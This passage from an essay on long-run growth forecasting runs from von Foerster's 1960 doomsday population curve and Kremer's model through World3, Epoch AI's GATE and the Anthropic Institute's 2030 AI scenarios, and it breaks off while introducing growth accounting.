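$$N(t)=\frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.990}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The denominator is roughly the number of years left until late 2026, and as it shrinks to zero, $N$ goes to infinity. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining, whereas an exponentially growing population doubles at fixed intervals. The formula's typical error on the 24 estimates was about 7 percent.

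The table compares the formula's results with the actual figures. The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the others are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | −7% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6% |
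| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | +13% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | +240% |

For about three decades the formula predicted population well, if anything slightly underestimating it. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway to the date. At about that time population fell below the formula's prediction, and the gap then widened very fast.

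Judged by growth rate, the formula looks even more accurate through 1990. It implies population growth of 1.98 percent a year from 1960 to 1990, and the actual rate was 1.91 percent. From 1960 to 2020, however, it implies 3.8 percent a year, against an actual 1.6 percent. A much simpler forecast did better. Holding growth at its 1950s rate of 1.8 percent would have given 5.2 billion people in 1990 and 9.0 billion in 2020, both closer to the actual population than the formula's figures.

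The curve's failure was also visible earlier in the growth rate than in the population count. The curve implied that population growth would pass 2.1 percent around 1980 and reach 3.7 percent in 2000. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) reports that growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. By the 1980s growth was clearly below the curve's rate, but population stayed above the curve for another decade.

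Von Foerster and colleagues considered their extrapolation short because continuing to 2026 extended their almost 2,000-year record by only 4 percent. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to date doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. But the data fall on a straight line only if the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of the years remaining until doomsday, and on that axis the distance from 1958 to 2026 is infinite. Their margin of error for the date, plus or minus 5.5 years, assumes that the curve is the right one. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online demonstration of the equation, notes that a doomsday around 2100 with a slightly larger exponent also fits the data reasonably well.

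Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the date was a joke and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster wanted people to limit population growth themselves before the planet's finite resources did it for them. The historian MacEachern, who has worked through von Foerster's papers, agrees in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that he favoured deliberate limits, but finds the doomsday article vague about what they should be.

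The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on population continuing to grow as it had over the previous 2,000 years, so a departure from the curve could not prove it wrong. The paper does make one testable forecast, stated "with considerable confidence", that technology will keep feeding everyone for at least three more generations. So far, food production has kept pace with a population that has grown from 3 billion to more than 8 billion.

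### How more people could mean faster growth

Among animals in a limited space, population growth usually slows as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human population growth can instead speed up, because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at dealing with nature.

Suppose the growth rate depends on the size of the population in this way:

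$$\frac{dN}{dt}=a\,N^{1+b}$$

If $b$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $b$ is negative, growth slows as the population gets larger. If $b$ is above zero, however slightly, the population reaches infinity in finite time. The number of years this takes is

$$t^{*}=\frac{1}{b\,r_0}$$

where $r_0=aN_0^{\,b}$ is the growth rate at the start. With $b=1$ and growth of 2 percent a year, infinity is 50 years away. With $b=0.1$ it is 500 years away. The 1960 curve has $b$ very close to 1 and a growth rate of about 1.5 percent in 1960, which gives its 67 years.

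Kremer, an economist, derived a value of $b$ from three assumptions about how societies worked before modern times. First, people produce output $Y$ on a fixed amount of land, using technology $T$:

$$Y=T\,P^{1-\beta}$$

$P$ is population, and $\beta$ is the share of output that goes to land, perhaps a third. Because the amount of land is fixed, income per person, $T/P^{\beta}$, falls as population grows.

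Second, families grow when income is above subsistence and shrink when it is below, so population settles at the size that brings income back to subsistence. Better technology eventually raises population and leaves income per person unchanged. A 1 percent improvement supports $1/\beta$ percent more people.

Third, each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and once someone has it everyone can use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many ideas, and the growth rate of technology is $gP$, where $g$ is the number of ideas per person. Putting the three together gives

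$$\frac{\dot P}{P}=\frac{g}{\beta}\,P$$

The dot means change per year. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so $b=1$, almost exactly what von Foerster's curve had found.

Roodman gives an example with round numbers, in which output adds to every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Those four units of output then add four units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6. The inputs have tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Output grows faster than the inputs because every worker and machine can use the same idea at once. If technology did not improve, output would grow only in proportion to the other inputs.

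### Kremer's tests

Kremer tested this model against estimates of world population going back a million years. If the model is right, a graph of the population growth rate against population should be a straight line through zero. Across 37 periods, growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each extra billion people, and the fitted line passed very close to zero. Starting from the population of 1960, growth along this line would make population infinite in about 2023.

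In Kremer's test, population level explained 92 percent of the variation in growth. That figure overstates how well the model fits, because growth rates were tiny for most of the million years and the fit depends heavily on the last few centuries. When Kremer gave more weight to longer periods, the share fell to 62 percent, but the slope hardly changed.

Kremer's second test doesn't depend on the modern period. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By about 1500, the regions' ranking by technology matched their ranking by land area, from the Old World down to Tasmania, where people lacked even the boomerangs and bone tools of mainland Australia. The chance of four regions falling in that order by luck is 1 in 24. This is suggestive, but four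 regions are very few, and they differed in many ways besides size, including which plants and animals people could domesticate. The model also gets the Americas badly wrong, predicting about 0.06 people per square kilometre in 1500, while Kremer's source gives 0.36.

Separate evidence supports the assumption that better technology led to more people. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialisation and found that better technology and land made populations larger but not noticeably richer.

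The usual objection to this work is that nobody knows accurately how many people were alive in 5000 BC. Roodman quotes the compilers of the most widely used population figures, who write that "we haven’t just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Kremer replies that random errors would work against his result. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what his model predicts. He also found that growth rose clearly with population in three other sets of estimates. His reply is weaker if the compilers shared a belief about how population behaved, though Kremer thinks they believed it rose in steps after big inventions, which would not favour his model.

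The objection is stronger for output. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998) describes one way to estimate income per person before 1820, which is to assume a fixed relationship between income and population growth and work backwards. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400. Most of a long output series is therefore the population series in different units, so a curve that fits both provides roughly one piece of evidence rather than two.

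### Richer families had fewer children

In Kremer's model, technology improves faster as population rises. Families can only grow so fast, so population eventually cannot absorb all the gains and income per person rises. At higher incomes people have fewer children, for reasons that include the value of parents' time, the cost of education and better wages for women. Population growth then falls without famine or overcrowding.

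According to Davidson, more output stopped producing more people in the leading economies around 1880. Since about 1900, growth in those countries has been roughly constant instead of accelerating.

Poorer countries went through the same change much later. Medicine and better food supplies cut their death rates while birth rates were still high, and world population growth kept accelerating until the 1960s. The 1960 curve therefore kept fitting world population for a century after the loop had broken in the most technologically advanced countries, which means that even a good fit over two millennia does not show that the cause behind it still operates.

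Women had an average of 5.3 children in 1963 and have about 2.2 now (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families at just above two children, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes as possible means. Some governments did use coercion, most notably China's, but fertility also fell in countries that did not.

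### Adding chance to the curve

In 2020, Roodman returned to the problem using world output instead of population, because he thinks output better measures a society's capacity to innovate. He also added random shocks to the growth equation to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He hoped the shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

David Roodman's "Modeling the Human Trajectory" fits a growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, when output was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, and then simulates thousands of possible histories. In one of them, growth explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it has not exploded by AD 5000. In simulations that start from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the paths, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$.

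That last number isn't a real probability, and Roodman doesn't treat it as one. It assumes that the model is right and will stay right, a flaw it shares with the 5.5 years in the 1960 paper. The model's record gives reason to doubt that assumption. Roodman fitted the model to data up to each of several dates and compared the next outcome with the simulated paths. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of them, because the Industrial Revolution sped growth up more than earlier history suggested. Since 1990 the outcomes have all been low compared with the simulated paths.

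Population growth likewise fell below the 1960 curve before population itself did. On Roodman's simple curve, which leaves out random shocks, world output reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Actual output has grown roughly 3 percent a year since 2019, and it would now have to grow about 17 percent a year for eleven years to reach that level on time.

Roodman reads the infinity in these curves as a sign that the equation stops being accurate once some factor it omits becomes important. One such factor is the time people need to adopt inventions, which alone prevents infinite growth but not very fast growth. Another is natural resources. When he adds a stock of resources that production uses up, output explodes and then collapses. He takes these results as evidence that long-run growth is unstable in both directions, and suggests AI as the most plausible route to another acceleration.

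### Machines that do research

Davidson argues that AI could replace the link that broke around 1880. If AI systems can substitute very well for people in both production and research, then more ideas lead to more output, more output pays for more AI systems, and those systems produce more ideas. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as turning money into researchers. Rich societies have found it hard to raise birth rates, but they can buy computers quickly.

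In their 2023 review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu base the case for explosive growth on returns to scale. An economy with twice the workers, machines and ideas produces more than twice as much, but the number of human workers has not kept up with the other inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think high confidence is justified yet.

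Whether the loop would really accelerate depends on how much harder ideas get to find. Growth economists, Kremer among them, often write the output of research as

$$\dot T=g\,R^{\lambda}\,T^{\varphi}$$

where $R$ is the number of researchers. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. If each advance makes the next one harder, $\varphi$ is low and may be negative. What matters is the ratio $\rho=\lambda/(1-\varphi)$, which says roughly how many percent technology eventually gains from 1 percent more researchers.

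When people do the research and their number grows at rate $n$, technology settles into steady growth at the rate $\rho n$. This describes the last century or so fairly well. If output can buy researchers, growth accelerates as long as

$$\beta<\rho$$

where $\beta$ is now the share of output that goes to inputs that extra output can't multiply. These include land and all the human labour that machines have not replaced.

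Estimates of $\rho$ differ by a factor of six. Kremer assumed that technology grows 2 percent a year when population grows 1 percent, which makes $\rho$ equal to 2. At that value the condition always holds, since a share can't exceed 1, and automating research alone would be enough to set off the acceleration.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research effort directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that it had risen 23-fold in the United States since the 1930s, while growth had not risen. Keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their estimate for the whole economy implies a $\rho$ of about 0.32.

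With $\rho$ at 0.32, growth accelerates only when less than about a third of output goes to inputs that can't be multiplied, such as human labor. American workers currently receive around 60 percent of income, so machines would have to do all the research and about half of the other work that firms now pay people to do. This assumes that the remaining human work keeps a fixed share of income. If that work were slow enough to hold back all other tasks, its share would rise and acceleration would require still more automation.

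Research may not get harder for machines in the way it does for people. Benjamin Jones, one of the economists who commented on Davidson's report, has argued elsewhere that each generation has to learn more before it reaches the frontier, so inventors start later and work in larger teams. Copies of an AI system don't each need years of study. But if research has become harder because the easy discoveries have already been made, machines will face the same problem.

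The failure of the 1960 forecast is only weak evidence against this argument. That curve failed because people chose to have fewer children as they got richer, and nobody has shown that people and companies will buy fewer computers as the economy gets richer. But investment in AI also depends on human choices. Companies could stop expanding if returns fall, voters could object to data centres, and governments could restrict the systems. A forecast of explosive growth from AI depends on investment continuing, much as the 1960 forecast depended on people's decisions about how many children to have continuing as before. It therefore needs evidence about investment as well as about what AI can do.

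### The 2 percent trend as a rival forecast

The simplest competing forecast is that income per person at the frontier will keep growing at about 2 percent a year. Over long periods of American growth since 1870, this forecast is off by at most half a percentage point, but the 2 percent figure comes from the same data. A forecaster in 1900 who extrapolated the nineteenth-century rate for Western Europe and the United States, about 1.2 percent, would have underestimated annual growth over the next century by 0.7 percentage points.

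Extrapolating the acceleration would have been much less accurate. Growth in those countries had risen about eightfold from its pre-1820 rate of 0.15 percent a year. Another eightfold rise would have meant growth of about 10 percent a year in the twentieth century, but actual growth was under 2 percent.

World output shows the same thing. By Davidson's figures, its growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the intervals had kept shrinking in proportion, the third would have taken about 40 years, and growth would have reached 30 percent in the 1940s. Advocates of an AI explosion can reply that the intervals stopped shrinking when the feedback loop broke, and that AI would restart it. But that argument has to rely on the feedback mechanism, because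 the curve has been wrong for about eighty years.

If ideas are getting harder to find, steady growth has depended on a rapidly rising number of researchers, which is also a problem for the 2 percent forecast. Davidson points out that population growth is slowing, so the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and income growth with it. He therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century. World fertility may already be too low to keep population constant, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). Countries such as China and India can still train a larger share of their people as scientists, but no country can raise that share forever. On this model, 2 percent growth could last to 2100 only with a new source of researchers, possibly AI, or if ideas stopped getting harder to find.

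## Simulation models, from The Limits to Growth to AI scenarios

A simulation model has separate equations for parts of the economy, such as population, farmland or factories, whereas a fitted curve describes the whole economy with one equation. A computer calculates year by year how the parts change together, so a modeller can change one assumption and see how everything else changes. The best-known example is the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at MIT. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, officials and scientists, had asked them how long population and industry could keep growing on a finite planet.

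### How World3 works

The MIT model, World3, treats the world as a single country and runs from 1900 to 2100. It tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, nonrenewable resources and long-lived pollution. Population and capital feed their own growth, because more people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build more factories. Hunger, pollution and resource depletion slow this growth, but usually after a delay, so the economy can grow well past what the planet can support.

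In the book's main scenario, the standard run, growth ends because resources run short. The team assumed that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. While more than 60 percent of the original stock remains, extraction takes up only 5 percent of industrial capital. That share rises as miners turn to poorer deposits, reaching half when 30 percent of the stock remains. In the model, factories last 14 years, and it takes three units of the remaining capital to produce one unit of output a year. Replacing worn-out factories therefore takes 23 percent of industrial output at first and 43 percent when extraction uses half the capital. Eventually investment no longer covers replacement, industry shrinks, farms and hospitals lose their supplies, and death rates rise.

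Doubling the resources lets industry grow for longer, until pollution rather than resource depletion causes the collapse. Adding recycling, cleaner factories, higher crop yields and better birth control postpones the end of growth, but not past 2100. The book's stable run requires holding population steady from 1975 and industrial capital steady from 1990, and adopting much of that technology.

Doubling the resources helps so little because of compounding. If a stock would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, and use grows at rate $r$, it lasts

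$$t=\frac{\ln(1+rs)}{r}$$

years. With $s$ at 250 and use growing 4 percent a year, the stock lasts 60 years. Doubling it buys 16 more years, and a stock five times as large lasts 98 years. But if use fell by 0.4 percent a year or faster, the original stock would never run out, because all future use would add up to no more than 250 years' worth. The result depends mostly on whether technology can cut resource use faster than the economy grows.

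### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate, criticised World2, an earlier model by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), and World3 itself in "Lethal Model 2" (1992). His main complaint was that the modellers had tested few of their equations against data and had left out prices. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so users economise or switch to aluminium, and mining companies look for more. He also objected to the treatment of technical progress. In the 1972 technology runs, resource use per unit of output drops to a quarter of its old level in 1975 and then stays there. With an improvement of 2 percent a year, it would have fallen to about a seventh after a century and kept falling.

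Nordhaus's 1992 estimates do imply that scarce land and resources lower growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. For *Models of Doom* (1973), a group at the University of Sussex reran World3 with steady yearly progress in finding resources, recycling and controlling pollution, which postponed the collapse indefinitely.

The Meadows team replied that prices were in the model implicitly, since it moves capital toward food or mining as either becomes scarce. They also said that the book offered scenarios, not forecasts, and its text does describe the graphs as "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only". Critics often treat the book's figures for oil as a failed prediction for 1992, and on this point the defence is fair. The book's table shows known reserves running out in 20 years if use keeps growing, but it also gives 50 years if reserves are five times larger.

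The defence doesn't cover the book's conclusion that, if growth trends continued unchanged, growth would end within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a sudden decline in population and industry. That is a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072, and its condition has already partly failed because the growth rate of world population has halved.

### Fifty years of data

In a 2008 paper, Graham Turner of the Australian research agency CSIRO compared the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000, and he later extended the comparison to 2010. He found that data on population, births and deaths, food, services, industrial output, pollution and remaining resources followed the standard run most closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, made a similar comparison using newer data and four runs of the model's 2004 version. The data most closely matched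 the run with doubled resources and the one with rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both within about a decade of her study, but only the doubled-resources run ends in a clear collapse.

In 2023 Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 of World3's parameters to fit the data as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, but most of its peaks are somewhat higher and come a few years later than in the original.

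These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly cover decades in which all the growth runs are still climbing. The standard run turns downward because extraction costs rise steeply once less than 60 percent of the resources remain, and data from before that point can't test that rise. Nobody knows how large the original stock was, so Turner had to use a range for what remains. Von Foerster's population formula also matched the data for thirty years before it went badly wrong.

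The scenario that best matches the data has also changed. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015. World output has since grown by about 3 percent a year and population by about 1 percent, so output per person has kept rising, and Herrington's data fitted runs that turn down later. This is consistent with either a late collapse or no collapse at all. Recalibrating the model can't settle which is right, because a model with a fixed resource stock and steeply rising extraction costs will almost always turn down at some point, and new data mostly change the date.

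### Epoch AI's GATE

AI researchers have built simulations with the same architecture, but their main feedback loop speeds up growth. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model, in which the economy invests in chips, chip factories, data centres, and research into better hardware and software. This investment produces effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute for training raises the share of work tasks that AI can do, and more for running the trained systems raises the number of digital workers. Both increase output, part of which funds further investment.

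An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions, aiming to maximise people's consumption over the long run. In the basic version, the planner also knows how AI will develop. Epoch AI chose this approach to avoid guessing how the AI industry will be organised, so the basic model describes the best possible investment path, not what companies are likely to do.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, revisited the model's results three months after its release. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and exceeding 30 percent a year requires AI to do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks. With default settings, the model gives world growth of 23 percent in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. The team had therefore built three optional settings that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors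 are unsure how far automation can go, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. With all three in use, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, which is about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies.

The model has already missed badly on investment. Its optimal spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, which is spread over several years. Adding limits on research returns and investor confidence to the model lowers the figure only to 15 percent of output.

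Potlogea and Ho could not explain why the gap was so large, and they took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as much evidence against the model. The planner invests heavily because full automation would capture most of the world's roughly $50 trillion in yearly wages, but real investors may doubt when that will happen, how large the gains will be, or whether they could keep them. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. They also worry that adding brakes until the results look sensible would just force the model to produce a desired answer.

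They recommend moderate confidence in either direction because critics attack the model from both sides. It leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and the robots needed for manual work, but also productivity growth outside AI and the possibility that AI could rapidly improve its own software. About a year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* said that GATE has more than forty parameters and that its add-ons can make the simulation especially unstable.

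### Weak links

Economists' usual objection to results like GATE's concerns weak links, tasks that stay slow and hold back everything that depends on them. The standard formula for output made from two equally important tasks is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac12\,y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\tfrac12\,y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the amounts of each task, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. Below 1, the tasks need each other. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 the formula becomes

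$$Y=\frac{2}{1/y_1+1/y_2}$$

With one unit of each task, output is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as abundant, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes that half of the work limitless, $1/y_1$ falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2.

This assumes that the people who used to do the first task do nothing afterwards. If they all move to the second task, its amount doubles as well, and output rises fourfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the general ceiling for this case. If a share $\alpha$ of tasks becomes limitless and everyone moves to the rest, output can rise at most by a factor of

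$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Share of tasks made limitless | $\sigma=0.25$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.61$ | $\sigma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 5.9 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 4 times | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 90% | 22 times | 100 times | 370 times | 100,000 times |

GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, so the model includes weak links. These limit the total gain from a given amount of automation, but growth can be very fast until it reaches that limit. At 30 percent automation, the limit is a gain of about 2.5 times, which is enough for five years of growth at 20 percent a year. This probably explains why Potlogea and Ho found that bottlenecks slowed the model less than they had expected.

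Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti projected a much more modest acceleration in a 2026 paper that fits a weak-link model to the history of American automation. In their projection, production and research become steadily more automated and growth accelerates, but output is only about 4 percent higher in 2040 and 19 percent higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Machines improve quickly, but people still do some of the tasks, and their slow productivity growth limits output.

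The reply is that the ceiling rises as automation spreads. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, each halving of the share of work that only people can do raises the ceiling fourfold. Sustaining 30 percent annual growth would require that share to shrink by about 12 percent every year indefinitely. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, contrast the Jones and Tonetti paper with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can keep accelerating despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Both sides accept weak links but disagree about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate of that speed on the past, which is a poor guide if AI automates work much faster than earlier machines did.

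Tadepalli tried to measure that speed for AI research itself, asking whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement with no extra chips or human researchers. This requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough and also to do more work with each chip, and neither can make up for the other. The rate of return on each must exceed 1, and the estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide uncertainty around both. The acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of simulated cases. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, and published estimates of it differ tenfold. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power for training and experiments, which could slow progress further. Even self-sustaining acceleration in AI research would not guarantee fast GDP growth, since the rest of the economy has its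 own weak links.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Jones also co-wrote the September 2026 scenarios from the Anthropic Institute, as did Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the reply by Davidson and colleagues. The model behind the scenarios divides workers into those in cognitive occupations, whom AI affects, and all others, whom it does not. Each scenario consists mostly of guesses about how much work AI can do in 2030, how much of that work people give it, how much it helps, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them.

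| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
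| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The parent company, Anthropic, sells AI systems and has an interest in how people see their effects. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes Korinek as an economist at the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. The paper's disclaimer attributes its views to the authors alone. It is hard to say which way the company's interest would bias the numbers, because the extreme scenario makes the product look powerful but also leaves nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed.

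The gain in TFP is roughly labour's share of income times the share of work done with AI times the productivity gain on that work. The model measures this last gain in logarithms, so a 123 percent improvement counts as 0.8. In the extreme scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 14 percent, close to the model's exact 13.4 percent. The rest of the 32 percent growth comes mainly from a capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

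The results therefore depend heavily on how fast the economy can add that capital. Korinek and colleagues set its responsiveness at 3, meaning that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. That is half of a published long-run estimate, but it implies more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They justify their choice by noting that investors around the world finance computing equipment and that companies can build it in a year or two. With a responsiveness of 1, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls to 21 percent, and the average wage ends up 9 percent lower than without AI instead of 10 percent higher. With unlimited capital at an unchanged return, the GDP gain rises to 43 percent.

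Research adds little to growth in the model. Ideas get harder to find, and AI raises research spending only in proportion to the GDP it adds, so even in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. Better ideas do not lead to better AI in the model, so it cannot produce runaway growth. Any gains from AI improving itself must be included in the assumed productivity numbers.

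They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it, and entered their answers into the model. The middle result was growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario, though only 3,259 people answered all the questions the model needed.

### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas think AI capabilities are already exploding, and they accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. In a textbook case where machines can do every task, output grows in proportion to the stock of machines. The economy's growth rate is then the share of output it invests, divided by the capital needed per unit of yearly output, minus the rate at which capital wears out. If it invests a quarter of its output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth would be only 2.1 percent at today's ratio of about 3.5 units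 of capital per unit of output. Reaching 15 percent would require the ratio to fall to 1.25, so each dollar of machinery would have to produce nearly three times as much. In this example, full automation would not bring double-digit growth unless machines also became much cheaper or more productive.

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, and they doubt that all five will. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they don't call it a forecast. The table compares their list with the extreme scenario, which reaches double digits.

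| Assumption in Moll and Imas | In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario |
|---|---|
| Automation is fast and covers the whole economy | AI does 30 percent of all work, and none of it is manual |
| People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated | Spending shifts toward work people still do, and wages in the other occupations end up 34 percent higher than without AI |
| Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it | The model has no shortages of demand, and investment rises strongly |
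| AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy economic value | The model leaves out catastrophic risks |
| Technology grows explosively because AI automates research | The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger |

The extreme scenario reaches 15 percent without fully meeting the first and last assumptions, so "all" seems too strong a requirement for a single year of very fast growth. Moll and Imas would lose their wager against 15 percent if that one year occurred. But the scenario's growth comes from a one-time shift of work to machines, and it would fade as less cognitive work remained to automate. Their list better describes what several decades of such growth would require.

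The assumption about buyers looks weakest in the extreme scenario. Total wages are almost the same as they would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher, so nearly all the gain goes to people who own machines, buildings and shares. If they spent little of it and companies stopped investing, sales could fall short. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't produce that kind of slump.

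### Which numbers decide the answer

| Model | Decisive number | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World3 | Resources left in 1970 | 250 years of use | Assumed |
| World3 | Capital needed for extraction | 5% at first, 50% when 30% of the stock remains | Assumed |
| GATE | Computing power needed for full automation | Set by the user | Nobody has observed it |
| GATE | Elasticity between tasks | About 0.61 | Evidence and expert opinion |
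| Anthropic Institute | Share of work done with AI in 2030 | 4 to 30% | Assumed, from a measured start |
| Anthropic Institute | Responsiveness of capital | 3 | Half of a long-run estimate |

In both generations of model, the numbers that most affect the results are mostly assumptions, while the measured ones tend to describe the starting point. The most influential assumption has changed, however. World3's builders allowed for too little technical progress, and their growth runs ended in decline. The AI modellers build their models around rapid technical progress, so their results depend on how quickly firms adopt it and what holds it back.

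A model can still allow for too little progress, though. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's earlier models of how computing power drives AI with what happened. The models came close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve about fourfold at the assumed rate and about 240-fold at the actual one.

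The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, by contrast predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in the first year ran at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Both checks concern AI itself, and neither tests predictions of its effect on GDP.

One advantage of the AI scenarios over World3 is that surveys and usage data can estimate their key quantity, the share of work done with AI, every year, whereas nobody can count the copper still underground. Korinek and colleagues' starting figures imply a share of about 1.4 percent in mid-2026. That share would have to double every nine or ten months to reach the extreme scenario by 2030, every 13 or 14 months for the substantial one, and about every 28 months for the modest one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how fast capabilities and adoption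 are moving. Telling the scenarios apart by GDP will take longer, because almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027.

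## Productivity projections before, during and after the computer boom

Growth accounting should be a safer basis for forecasts than simulation models, because it uses numbers that statistical agencies publish every year, while simulation models depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. American economists have used growth accounting to project productivity for more than thirty years, a period that includes the whole computer boom, and many of them recorded their forecasts.

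### What a forecaster has to guess

For output per hour, the growth accounting identity is

$$g_y = v_K\,g_k + v_L\,g_q + g_A$$

Here $g_y$ is the growth of output per hour, $g_k$ the growth of capital per hour, and $g_A$ the growth of TFP. Labour quality, which grows at $g_q$, rises as the workforce gains education and experience. The terms $v_K$ and $v_L$ are the shares of income that go to capital and labour.

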